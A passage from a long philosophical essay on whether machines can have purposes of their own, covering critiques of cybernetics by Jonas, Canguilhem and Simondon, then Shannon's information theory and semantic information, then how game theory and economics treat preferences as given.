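Nahas argues that every goal needs an agent, meaning an entity to which we can attribute the goal as its own. In the third chapter of his 2025 thesis, he combines Jonas's critique with those of two French philosophers, Georges Canguilhem and his student Gilbert Simondon. On his reading, cybernetics has no way to determine which things are agents, no adequate account of norms and a mistaken view of artefacts.

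The first failure comes from ignoring what kind of thing is behaving. We readily say that the pilot of an aeroplane is the one who wants to land. But if feedback is all that counts, the pilot and the aeroplane form one purposeful system, which we could extend to include the control tower. Simondon complained that cybernetics takes individual systems as given without explaining what makes something an individual. He compared an organism with a crystal growing in a solution that holds more dissolved material than it can stably keep. The crystal grows only at its edge and stops when it has used up the excess, whereas an organism keeps renewing its capacity to change throughout its body.

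Simondon also held that a machine can adapt only by changing its relation to its surroundings, whereas a living thing can invent new structures inside itself. Ashby's homeostat is a partial exception. It changed its own connections, but only among those Ashby had provided.

On norms, Jonas returned to the cerebellar patient who spills his glass of water. He objected that the patient is failing to drink, and that without this goal his tremor would be a movement like any other. Canguilhem, who wrote his thesis in medicine, denied that illness is a departure from the average. He argued that people were ill before there were doctors to diagnose them, and that a sick person's reaction is already an attempt to live under new conditions. The patient might learn to hold the glass in both hands, for example, so his tremor is only a small part of his response to thirst.

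Cybernetics has a notion of error, but it runs into difficulty when the controller itself is faulty. Suppose a thermostat with a bad sensor holds the room at 26 degrees although the dial is set to 20. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 26. As Bedau notes, a purely behavioural test will assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system. We can call the thermostat faulty only by referring to the people who made it or live with it.

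Canguilhem's point about artefacts was partly historical. A pulley is obviously an extension of the arm that pulls the rope. Automata store their own energy and run unattended, so once people began to build them, it was easier to forget that they were tools too. People then explained living bodies by comparing them with tools that living bodies had made. Nahas concludes that we can't explain what an agent is by starting from artefacts, because the purposes of artefacts depend on the purposes of agents. A cyberneticist who starts from artefacts makes the same mistake as the people who compared bodies with automata.

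### Needs and concerns

Jonas's torpedo is a good counterexample to the claim that feedback is enough to give something a purpose of its own, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. The torpedo has feedback, but it succeeds by blowing itself up, and it is hard to name anything that goes well for the torpedo when that happens. A honeybee may also die when it stings, but it has spent the rest of its life feeding and sheltering.

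A defender of Rosenblueth and Wiener could reject the first premise and say that purpose is just a pattern of behaviour, so the torpedo has everything that purpose requires. That position is consistent, and it may suit an engineer who wants to compare two control systems. But anyone who takes it gives up the distinction between the machine's goal and the navy's, and so is no longer trying to answer whose goal the torpedo pursues.

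The argument does not show that machines can't have needs. A robotic vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, so in a sense it needs electricity. But if it gets stuck under a sofa for a month, it will work as before once someone charges it, whereas a cat locked in a shed for a month without food or water dies. A machine that had to work all the time to stop its own parts from falling apart would be more like the cat. Jonas's three premises don't exclude such a machine, and feedback might well help keep it going.

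The phrase "need or concern" is also ambiguous. A plant needs water without caring about it. A hunger striker cares about her cause and refuses the food she needs, and her goal is as much her own as any goal can be. Jonas can plausibly say that she has concerns only because she is a living thing with needs, but needs and concerns are still different. A self-repairing machine might have needs and care about nothing. Whether those needs would give it purposes of its own depends on whether a plant's needs give it purposes, and critics of cybernetics disagree about that. Taylor ties purpose to beliefs and desires, which excludes plants, while Bedau ties it to interests, which includes them.

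### Goals that someone designed

Many people would say that even a self-repairing machine could have only its designer's purposes. Nahas comes close to this view when he criticises the biological idea of a genetic program. He writes that a program is an artefact and has a purpose only because someone designed it for that purpose.

But a thing with an extrinsic purpose can also have an intrinsic one. Farmers bred carthorses to pull loads, but a carthorse drinks to quench its own thirst. A couple may have a daughter so that someone will inherit the farm. If she grows up wanting the farm, the wish is hers, even though her parents had that plan for her before she was born.

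A defender of Jonas can reply that breeders and parents start with living things, whose needs they didn't invent, whereas an engineer would have to build a need from scratch. This difference is a reason to examine closely any claim that a machine has needs, but it doesn't prove that no one could build such a machine.

A torpedo without a designer wouldn't have a purpose of its own either. If a storm in a scrapyard threw together a working torpedo identical to the navy's, it would have no extrinsic purpose, because nobody made it for anything. It would still chase ships, but it would have no more need to hit them than the navy's torpedo does.

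Where a goal came from is therefore evidence of whose goal it is, but not proof. When an engineer chose the set point and could change it with no loss to the machine, we have good reason to call the goal hers. If changing the goal could leave the machine worse off, that reason would be much weaker, whoever built the machine. Nahas is right that the first purposes can't have come from a designer, since a designer already has purposes. Artefacts therefore can't explain how purpose began, but some might still acquire purposes later.

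### Jonas against a science of purpose

Jonas denied that any natural science, not just cybernetics, could account for purpose. He imagined an observer who knew everything about the world that physics can describe. He thought this observer would see matter coming together and dispersing, and would have no reason to treat an organism as more than a temporary collection of particles. Jonas wrote that "life can be known only by life", meaning that we can recognize an organism as something more because we are alive ourselves and have felt need.

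Sachs agrees with Jonas that feedback can't explain the difference between an organism's purposes and a guided missile's, because a feedback loop passes information around a structure that it does nothing to maintain. But he concludes that Jonas was wrong to think science can't explain the difference. He points to the organisational theory of life, which describes another kind of causal circle, in which a system's activity maintains the conditions for its own existence. Biologists can state and test this theory without appealing to what being alive feels like.

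The imaginary observer supports Jonas's argument less than he supposed. Someone limited to the vocabulary of physics would also overlook thermostats and pawnshops, yet heating and credit can both be studied scientifically. We may recognise living things because we are alive, much as we recognise toothache in others because we have had it, but dentists still explain toothache by decay and infection.

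The other half of the verdict is less secure, because Sachs admits in a note that the organisational theory arguably identifies the kind of causation that purpose rests on without showing how purpose came from systems that had none. He thinks Deacon's 2012 work gets further on that question. The organisational theory might therefore explain what makes an organism's goals its own without explaining how purpose first arose.

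## Information theory: what counts as relevant is decided outside the theory

Feedback depends on signals, and Shannon's theory deals with how well signals of any kind can be transmitted. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes the basic problem as reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another point. His solution worked so well that people began to look to it to explain what messages mean, which he had deliberately left out.

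### From source to destination

In Shannon's model, a source produces a message and a transmitter turns it into a signal. The signal travels along a channel, where noise may alter it, to a receiver that turns it back into a message for the destination. When the woman described earlier waits for news of her brother's operation, the source is the surgeon, the transmitter is a clerk tapping out dots and dashes, and the channel is a wire. The receiver is a second clerk who writes down the words, and the destination is the woman.

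Shannon measured information by counting the possible messages and taking the logarithm. Two punched cards can hold far more patterns than one, but we would normally say they hold twice as much information, and the logarithm gives that answer. If the logarithm is in base 2, the unit is the bit. A teletype machine with 32 equally likely symbols sends five bits with each symbol, because 2⁵ = 32.

When some messages are likelier than others, the average information per message is the entropy of the source:

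H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of message x, and the sum runs over every message the source might produce. If nine in ten such patients recover, H for the telegram about the brother drops from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, but his life matters to his sister as much as before.

Engineers use these probabilities to send messages in less time. Morse code gives E, the most common letter in English, a single dot, and gives longer signals to rare letters such as Q and Z. Shannon also mentions standard greetings and anniversary telegrams, which companies sent as short runs of numbers. Both systems give short codes to whatever people send often, whether or not it is important.

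### Why Shannon left meaning out

Shannon knew that messages usually refer to something, but he called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer has to design a telegraph line before anyone knows what people will send over it, so it has to work for every possible message. She can find out how often each letter occurs by counting letters in a newspaper. Finding out what each telegram will mean to its recipient would require knowing about every customer's life, and it wouldn't help her transmit the signal accurately over a long cable.

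Shannon also showed how closely nonsense can match the statistics of English. He chose words at random, making each word follow the one before it as often as it does in real English, and got a passage that begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". A code based on how often pairs of words occur would compress this passage about as well as a page of real prose. Weaver concludes more generally, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information.

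### The distortion measure

Shannon's phrase "exactly or approximately" leaves room for the user's interests. A telephone doesn't have to transmit sounds too high for people to hear, and a newspaper photograph can lose some detail without readers minding. To say how good an approximation is, the engineer needs a distortion measure, a function d(x, y) that states how bad it is for the user to receive y when the source produced x. In rate-distortion theory, which Shannon set out in full in 1959, she can then calculate how little information will do:

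R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all ways of producing Y from X for which the average of d(X, Y) is at most D

X is what the source produces and Y is what the user receives. Their mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. R(D) is the smallest number of bits per message that keeps the average distortion at or below D, if the engineer can encode long runs of messages together.

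Suppose a weather station sends one of four equally likely reports each day: rain and warm, rain and cold, dry and warm, or dry and cold. The entropy of this source is 2 bits. A farmer with hay in the field cares only whether it will rain. Her distortion measure is 0 if the message is right about rain and 1 if it is wrong, whatever it says about the temperature, so she needs 1 bit a day to avoid error. A walker choosing a coat and a hat cares about both rain and temperature. His distortion is 0 only if the message is right about both, so he needs 2 bits. Someone who plans to stay in bed all day doesn't care about either, so every message has a distortion of 0 and they need 0 bits.

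The users still need different amounts of information even if they can tolerate some mistakes. If the farmer can accept a wrong forecast on 11 days in 100, she needs half a bit a day. The walker needs about 1.33 bits for the same error rate.

Mistakes also don't have to count equally. Suppose rain on uncovered hay costs the farmer £100, while bringing the hay in on a dry day wastes £10 of labour. Without a forecast, she should bring the hay in every day, which wastes an average of £5 of labour a day. On this measure R(5) is zero, and the station is useful to her only if it can reduce that average below £5. The theory shows how many bits that takes, but the £100 and the £10 depend on the price of hay and the cost of labour.

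The distortion measure has the same role here as the set point in the equation for the heated room. The weather determines the probabilities, just as it determined the outside temperature, but only the distortion measure makes one message better than another. The farmer's measure resolves the content question by explaining why the station should report rain and not warmth, but it doesn't explain why she wants dry hay.

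### Attempts to bring relevance inside the theory

Weaver wanted to extend the theory to meaning. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) divides communication into three levels. Level A is the technical problem of how accurately people can transmit symbols. Level B is how precisely the symbols convey the desired meaning, and Level C is how effectively that meaning affects conduct in the desired way. Shannon's mathematics applies directly only to Level A, but Weaver rightly noted that it may also bear on the others. If noise changes "recovered" to "recalled" in a telegram, for instance, the message fails at all three levels. However, Levels B and C are both defined in terms of what is "desired", and the scheme doesn't explain what makes a meaning or an effect the desired one.

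The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek published in 2000, goes further because it removes the need to score every possible error by hand. The user names a second variable, Y, that she wants to know about. The method then compresses the original data X into a summary T that keeps as much information about Y as possible, by minimising

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The first term is a penalty for keeping information about the data, and the second is a reward for keeping information about Y. The number β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. If X is the four-way weather report and Y is whether it rains, the best summary is empty when β is below 1, and keeps the rain and drops the temperature when β is above 1. If Y is instead whether the day will be warm, the same method keeps the temperature and drops the rain.

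This is an advance, since it may be much easier to collect examples of Y than to write down a penalty for every error. With a recording of someone's voice, Y could be the words, the speaker's identity or the speaker's mood, and the method would keep different features of the sound for each. But the user still has to choose Y, and nothing in the recording makes one choice right for everyone.

Signalling games involve more than a choice by the user because the signals start with no meaning. The philosopher David Lewis introduced them in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later studied how signals could acquire meaning through evolution and learning. For example, a shepherd on a hill can see whether rain is coming, but a farmer below cannot. The shepherd raises a red flag or a blue one, and the farmer brings in her hay or leaves it out. Both get a payoff of 1 if the hay is under cover on a wet day or out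 on a dry one, and 0 otherwise.

Neither flag means anything at first. Lewis showed that two codes, red for rain and blue for rain, are stable, meaning that neither player has a reason to abandon the code once both use it. Skyrms showed that the players can arrive at a code without agreeing on one or even understanding the game. Suppose each starts at random and becomes a little more likely to repeat any choice that was followed by success. If the red flag happens to succeed on a few early wet days, red becomes more likely on the next wet day, which gives the farmer more reason to treat it as a warning. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the pair will eventually settle on one of the two codes.

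This account describes how meaning can arise where there was none, and it meets a demand on explanations that the other approaches don't. It also shows what would have produced a different result. With different luck, blue might have become the warning, and if the payoffs had depended on warmth, the players could have learned flags for warm and cold. But the payoffs determine what the flags come to be about, so they play the same role as a distortion measure, and the players had them before the first flag went up.

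### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) object to approaches that start from a utility function, a distortion measure or an error to minimise. They argue that information defined this way is meaningful to the scientist who assigns the goal, not to the system. They propose using the system's continued existence as the goal, because nobody has to assign it. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing.

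To measure it, they divide the world into a system and its environment and choose a length of time, τ. They also choose a joint probability distribution over the starting states of the system and environment, and a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists after time τ. Their viability function is the negative of the entropy of the system's state. Only a tiny fraction of the ways of arranging a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if the future arrangement of its atoms is very uncertain, it will probably be dead.

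They then compare the system's viability at time τ in two cases. In the first, the system and its environment start out correlated, as they really are. In the second, the experimenter replaces their joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) with the product p(x₀)p(y₀), so the same systems and environments occur as often as before but are paired at random. The value of the information is the viability in the first case minus the viability in the second.

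Some birds hide food around a forest and remember where they put it. If an experimenter moves each bird to a random place, it can't find its stores, and more birds die within a year. Moving rocks from one field to another hardly affects how many crumble within a year. Like a bird, and unlike a rock, a hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, which it gets from warm water. But if we could move a hurricane to another stretch of warm sea, it would be much the same an hour later.

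Kolchinsky and Wolpert selectively scramble the information to find out which part of it matters. They group states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish the members of a group, and look for the grouping that keeps the least mutual information while leaving viability unchanged. They count the information this grouping keeps as semantic and the rest as meaningless to the system.

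They tested the method on a simulated agent that starts in the middle of five places, one of which contains food. Its memory holds the food's exact location, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent eats if it is within one place of the food, so it doesn't matter whether the food is in the second, third or fourth place. Merging these three places gives groups with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which correspond to about 1.37 bits of semantic information. The agent has no use for the remaining 0.95 bits. It can ignore the difference between the three middle places, much as the farmer could ignore the temperature, but nobody had to write down a distortion measure for it.

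The method also allows for error. A mutant bacterium might detect food and swim away from it. Scrambling the information would then help it survive, so the information's value would be negative. Mutual information alone is never negative, and a bare correlation cannot be mistaken.

### What viability and timescale assume

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function, and that this makes it look rather like a utility function. They reply that viability applies to every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that a system must continue to exist to achieve almost anything else. But a quantity can apply to a system without mattering to it, since a rock has an entropy even though crumbling isn't bad for the rock.

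Survival is not always an agent's goal, even though nearly every goal requires it. A Pacific salmon returns to the river where it hatched, spawns and dies. If an experimenter scrambled its sense of direction, it might well live longer. A measure based on survival would then give the salmon's information about its home river a negative value, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert associate with pathological behaviour, but a biologist would say that the salmon has succeeded.

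They acknowledge that negative entropy has its own problem. A man who turned into a rhinoceros would still score well, because humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy. They could instead measure the probability that the system remains in one of the states in which it can maintain itself. That would fit the idea of survival better, but someone would have to specify those states, which is extremely difficult even for a single bacterium.

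The choice of timescale can change how much value the theory assigns to a bird's memory of where it hid its food. The memory has almost no value over an hour, because no bird starves that quickly without its hidden food, or over a century, because every bird dies anyway. A year gives the sensible answer, but we choose a year because we already know how long birds live and how soon they starve. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend a timescale between a tenth of a second and a hundred years.

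The result also depends on the starting distribution and on where we draw the system's boundary. The hurricane scores low because the experimenter moves it only to other warm seas, and a distribution that included cold ones might give a different result. A thermostat with scrambled readings would last as long as any other, so the readings have almost no value to it, as Jonas would have expected. But if we draw the boundary around the whole house, the same readings may help the system last by keeping the pipes from freezing and bursting.

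Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest, as future work, searching for the boundaries, timescales and starting distributions that give the highest scores, which might even identify agents automatically. This would make the results depend less on the scientist's choices, but it would still use continued existence as the standard. Whether survival is the basis of value is a question about living things that can't be answered by measuring information. Their definition goes further than the others towards answering the ownership question, because it ties the importance of information to what happens to the system itself. It doesn't address the origin question, because they want a definition that applies whatever a system's history.

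### Two meanings of "information"

Sherman and Deacon object to how the word "information" is used. On The Jim Rutt Show, Sherman called it double counting to define information as a physical difference and then treat it as being about something for someone. This step is common in arguments and often goes unremarked.

For example, trees in dry country grow wider rings in wet years, so there is mutual information between the rings and the rainfall, and there was long before anyone cut down a tree to look. This doesn't imply that the rings are a record for the tree, or that the tree uses them. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the rainfall contains exactly as much information about the rings as the rings do about the rainfall. Being about something is not symmetrical, since a weather report is about the rain but the rain isn't about the report.

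The interview gives a similar example with the word "complex". If complexity is the length of the shortest full description, a blended frog is more complex than a live one. Sherman prefers to call the live frog intricate, so that nobody can use a measure of disorder to explain its organisation.

Sherman and Deacon go a little too far when they claim that we call a pattern information only because we expect that someone can interpret it. Engineers routinely measure the bits in static that they never expect to interpret. But information measured in bits is different from information that someone can interpret, and anyone who moves from one sense to the other needs to justify the step.

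Shannon excluded meaning from his theory in the second paragraph of his paper, and none of his theorems depend on it. The charge of equivocation applies to people who use his measure to explain how anything comes to mean something, not to Shannon himself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert escape the charge because they add a further condition and say what it is.

### Ruyer on the origin of information

Ruyer thought that cybernetics itself had shown that machines couldn't be the source of meaning. *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* traces his argument to an admission by Wiener that no operation on a message can increase the information it carries from its source. Ruyer called this the conservation of information and compared a machine that created information to a perpetual motion machine. A telephone, he wrote, can no more start talking by itself than a wheel can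 start turning because someone has fixed it to an axle. His argument runs as follows:

1. Machines can store, copy and pass on information, but they can't create it.
2. If people were machines of the same kind, they couldn't create it either.
3. Messages exist, so something must have created the information in them.
4. Therefore people are not machines of that kind.

Wiener's point is correct. If a clerk copies out the sister's telegram, the copy can't contain more information about the operation than the telegram did. But this limits only what a machine can pass on about a particular source. If "information" is meant in Shannon's sense, the first premise is false, because a machine that tosses a coin produces a new bit with every toss.

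Ruyer answered that expecting static on a telephone line to turn into a message is as hopeless as expecting water molecules to push a boat across the sea by luck. He was right that random bits are not a message, but he was now using "information" to mean content that has meaning, which Wiener's result doesn't cover. His argument seems to need both senses of the word, so it is open to the objection Sherman and Deacon make against the people Ruyer was attacking.

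Chance can also do more when something tests the results, as the relays did in Ashby's homeostat. The machine broke no law of conservation, because it got its information about which connections were stable by trying them. But Ashby had supplied the test, so the homeostat would have been a better example for Ruyer than the telephone.

Ruyer (1966), in *La lecture et ses implications*, uses reading to contrast physical and psychological information. Shuffling a pack of cards increases its disorder, but if I lay the cards face up on a table, their order hardly matters, because I can see each one and put them back in order whenever I like. He compares a translating machine to the lock of a safe, which opens only for the right sequence of letters. A postman delivers a letter to "Meurte-et-Moselle" despite the missing h, while the machine rejects the whole word. A modern spelling checker would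 put the h back, so this test no longer separates people from machines. It is still reasonable to doubt that the checker understands the address, but its mistakes are no longer the evidence for that doubt.

In *Ruyer and His Elements Towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, Gagnon (2024) writes that Ruyer reserves the creation of information for a "framing consciousness". Gagnon partly agrees with François Bonsack's 1965 criticism of the idea that information comes only from humans, and thinks some of what Ruyer wrote in the first edition implies that the world couldn't sustain order without a human being to impart it. Ruyer avoids that conclusion in his wider philosophy by extending a more basic kind of consciousness to all organisms, and he places meanings in a realm of ideal possibilities outside space and time. This makes him a preformationist in Sherman and Deacon's sense,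 because he explains the origin of information only by starting from something that already has meaning.

His idea of framing doesn't depend on that philosophy. *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla* (Woodward, 2023) reports that in 1954 Ruyer described a self-driving car steered by radar or photoelectric cells. Ruyer imagined people fearing that such cars would first follow a programmed road, then choose a route from a guide to scenic roads, and finally explore the roads and decide for themselves which were scenic. He called these fears childish, because people would always set the purposes that the machines served. Woodward notes that Ruyer also doubted that machines would ever do well at crosswords, translation or chess. But a car that found scenic roads by a rule its owner had chosen wouldn't refute him, however well it chose. Woodward suggests that Ruyer would be impressed only if the car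 went for a drive by itself, for fun. Ruyer was sure this would never happen, but Wiener's result doesn't support this prediction, because it limits what a machine can pass on about a source, not what a machine might come to want.

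## Game theory: preferences go in, strategies come out

Game theory deals with wanting more directly than control theory or information theory does, because every game specifies what each player prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to turn these preferences into numbers, and game theorists use the numbers to work out what the players will do.

### From preferences to utilities

In game theory, the chess scores of 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss are utilities, numbers assigned to outcomes so that a player prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility (the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Scoring a draw as a half means that the player would be equally happy with a draw or a fair coin toss to decide who wins.

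Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which such numbers exist. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that give each outcome a known probability. In its usual modern form it has four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the player either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
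3. Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
4. Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a gamble that might give her L to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her M.

If a player's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that she prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility.

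Suppose a chess player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble that gives her a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of losing. If we set the utility of a win at 1 and of a loss at 0, a draw has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Now her opponent offers a draw in a position where she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing. Playing on has an expected utility of 0.6, so she accepts the draw, whereas a player who values a draw at 0.5 would play on.

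Continuity guarantees that some chance of winning is as good to her as a draw. Independence lets us substitute that chance for a draw in any larger lottery. If the chance is 70 per cent, for example, then an even chance of a draw or a loss is as good to her as a 35 per cent chance of winning. This reduces every lottery over the three results to a single probability of winning, and she prefers the lottery with the highest.

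The utility function is unique except for its scale and its zero point. If we multiply her utilities by ten and add five, we get 15 for a win, 12 for a draw and 5 for a loss, and she makes the same choices. So a utility of 0.7 doesn't mean that she likes a draw 70 per cent as much as a win, because on the new scale the ratio is 80 per cent. Two players may also both assign a win a utility of 1 without it mattering equally to them.

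We worked out the 0.7 from the gambles she would accept, so it can't explain why she accepts them. She may hate losing, or she may need only half a point to win the tournament. The father who wants to lose to his daughter can satisfy the axioms too. The axioms do exclude some preferences. McCulloch's rats, whose preferences ran in a circle, violate transitivity, so no utility function over food, sex and avoiding a shock fits them. But the axioms restrict only how a player's preferences fit together, not what she prefers.

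### Two sisters and the price of bread

Ruth and Clara are sisters who each run a bakery on the same street. Every week, each charges either a high price or a low one. If both charge the high price, each makes a profit of £300, and if both charge the low price, each makes £100. If only one charges the low price, she takes all the customers and makes £500, while her sister makes nothing.

The profits, in hundreds of pounds, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If each sister cares only about her own profit, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Charging the high price means cooperating with the other sister, and charging the low price means defecting. If Clara's price is high, Ruth makes 5 by cutting hers and 3 by keeping it high. If Clara's price is low, Ruth makes 1 by cutting hers and 0 by keeping it high. Cutting is therefore Ruth's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for her whatever Clara does. The same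 is true for Clara, so they both cut their prices and make £100 each, when they could have made £300 each by keeping them high.

Now suppose each sister values her own profit plus *a* times the other's. If *a* is 0, she doesn't care how her sister does, and if it is 1, she cares as much about her sister's profit as her own. Her payoff, in game theory's strict sense, is this sum, not her profit alone, because a payoff includes everything that matters to the player.

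| Prices | Profits (Ruth, Clara) | Ruth's payoff | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1/2 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3, 3 | 3 + 3*a* | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Ruth high, Clara low | 0, 5 | 5*a* | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ruth low, Clara high | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both low | 1, 1 | 1 + *a* | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If Clara's price is high, Ruth gains 2 by cutting hers and costs Clara 3, so Ruth keeps her price high if 3*a* is more than 2, or *a* is above 2/3. If Clara's price is low, Ruth loses 1 by keeping hers high and Clara gains 4, so Ruth keeps her price high if 4*a* is more than 1, or *a* is above 1/4.

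Cutting the price is therefore dominant when *a* is below 1/4, and charging the high price is dominant when *a* is above 2/3. Between these values, Ruth's best reply is to do the opposite of what Clara does. The game then has three stable outcomes. In two of them, one sister charges the high price and the other the low one. In the third, each sister chooses at random, charging the high price with probability (4*a* − 1)/(1 + *a*), which is two weeks in three when *a* is a half.

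Game theory gives a solution for every value of *a*, but it doesn't determine which value is right. Ruth's *a* might be 0.8 because she and Clara shared a bedroom for fifteen years, and it might drop to 0 after a quarrel over their mother's will. A game theorist could work out how the quarrel would affect the price of bread, but she would have to learn about the quarrel from outside the theory.

Letting the sisters choose *a* wouldn't help. If Ruth could take a pill that made her care more about Clara, she would use the preferences she already had to decide whether to take it. This is the same regress as with set points. Evolutionary theorists try to stop it by asking which values of *a* natural selection would favour, but they have to add inheritance and reproduction to the game.

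### The case for taking preferences as given

Many economists see no fault in this. The British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics in 1932 as the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have other uses. In a passage reprinted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2023), Robbins writes that the economist is "not concerned with ends as such", and that the ends may be noble or base. DBx adds that a well-trained economist would find this almost trite.

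A nurse near the end of her shift may have to choose between sitting with a dying patient and finishing her records, and a burglar may have to choose between the silver and the safe before the owners come home. Each has to give up one thing to get another, and an economist can analyse both choices in the same way without approving of burglary or knowing why anyone takes it up.

Every theory takes some things as given. An astronomer predicting an eclipse takes the masses and present positions of the sun, the earth and the moon as given, and doesn't need to explain how the moon got there. Game theory can likewise take preferences as given when it studies strategy, but it then doesn't explain why people want what they want.

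Stigler and Becker (1977) defend given preferences more boldly in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title is the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes, which economists usually took to mean that an argument ends once someone traces it to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker propose instead that tastes hardly differ between people or change over time, so economists should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

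Their main example is a person who likes good music more the more she hears. They suggest that she wants musical appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill as a listener. Suppose a beginner needs three hours to get the enjoyment that an experienced listener gets in one. If an hour is worth £10 to each of them, the same enjoyment costs the beginner £30 and the experienced listener £10. As the beginner gains experience, the price of musical appreciation falls and she consumes more of it, although her taste for it hasn't changed.

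Heroin works the other way. Using it now makes euphoria more expensive to produce later, so the user gets less euphoria over time. He may still take more and more heroin if his demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls little as the price rises. Stigler and Becker treat fashion similarly. In their account, people who wear a bustle one year and laugh at it later have wanted social distinction throughout, and only the means of getting it has changed.

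This approach avoids a fault in ordinary appeals to taste. If someone explains a man's growing interest in Mozart by a change in his taste, they could have explained a loss of interest in the same way. Stigler and Becker call such explanations "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures". Their own theory would have the same fault if economists could attribute any change in listening to an unmeasured change in skill. Stigler and Becker reduce that risk by deriving predictions, such as that a tax will cut an addict's consumption only slightly if the addiction is harmful but much more if it is beneficial.

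But stable tastes are still an input. The theory explains why a woman listens to more Mozart by assuming that she wanted musical appreciation all along. Stigler and Becker compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. But geologists have explained how the Rocky Mountains formed, and Stigler and Becker write that they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

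The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg writes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) that tastes are intractable, but economists can't do without them, because tastes and expectations together determine what people choose.

### What a single ranking leaves out

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objects that his fellow economists give a person one preference ordering and use it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what he should do and what he actually does. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen as saying that a person with no use for distinctions between these four things "must be a bit of a fool".

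Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If Ruth keeps her price high because Clara's losses would make her miserable, she acts from sympathy, and her own welfare is at stake. She acts from commitment if she keeps it high because she promised their mother never to undercut Clara, even though she now finds Clara unbearable and would be happier with the money. A value of 0.8 for *a* would fit her prices in either case, so we can't infer from it which kind of reason she has.

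We could define utility as whatever a person's choices maximise. Then Ruth is maximising her own utility when she keeps the promise, and she would be even if she ruined herself for Clara's sake. In *Rational fools*, Sen calls this "definitional egoism", because anyone who chooses consistently counts as self-seeking.

The same gap affects the question of whose goal it is. Suppose Ruth falls ill, hires a manager and tells him to set prices exactly as she would. His choices fit the same utility function as hers, although he has never met Clara and cares only about his wages. The function describes what someone is pursuing in the bakery, but it doesn't show whether the person setting the prices has that goal or is following Ruth's instructions.

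Sen suggested that people can also rank whole preference orderings. A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke, for instance, ranks a non-smoker's preferences above his own. This describes the smoker better than a single ordering would, and it makes some sense of the idea that the craving isn't fully his. But the theory takes the ranking of orderings as given too.

Another economist, Samuel Bowles, argued in 1998 that markets and other institutions shape people's values and tastes. Economists call such preferences endogenous, meaning that they arise within the system under study. Bowles's paper belongs to a small literature on preferences that depend on policies and institutions. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) cites this literature as background.

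Suppose the sisters' landlord takes a share of both profits and wants to prevent a price war. He fines either sister £50 for any week in which she charges the low price. If *a* is 0.8, both were already charging the high price, and the fine gives them another reason to do so. But the fine may also lead them to see undercutting as something they can pay for. If *a* then falls to 0, cutting her price earns a sister 4.5 rather than 3 when the other's price is high, and 0.5 rather than 0 when it is low. Both therefore cut their prices, and the fine causes a price war.

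This limits the comparison with astronomy, because changing the rules people live under may change their preferences, whereas changing the moon's orbit doesn't change its mass. An economist can safely take preferences as given if the policy she is studying doesn't change them. Otherwise, she will get the wrong answer even to the questions Robbins thought belonged to economics.

Institutions may therefore explain much of what people prefer, but they don't explain how preferences began, because a fine or a market can influence only people who already want something, such as money or their neighbours' good opinion.

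### Reasons behind preferences

In their 2013 paper *Where do preferences come from?*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that a person's underlying preferences can change even when she learns nothing new. Standard theory lets preferences change only in response to new information. For example, a man who stops going to a restaurant because he hears that the kitchen is dirty still wants a good dinner that won't make him ill. Dietrich and List instead imagine a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity, although the crash need not have taught him anything new about poverty.

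*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) explains a person's preferences by the properties of the options. An option has many properties, but only some of them, called motivating reasons, motivate the person at any one time. A "weighing relation" ranks the possible combinations of reasons, and the person prefers one option to another if the motivating reasons true of the first rank higher than those true of the second.

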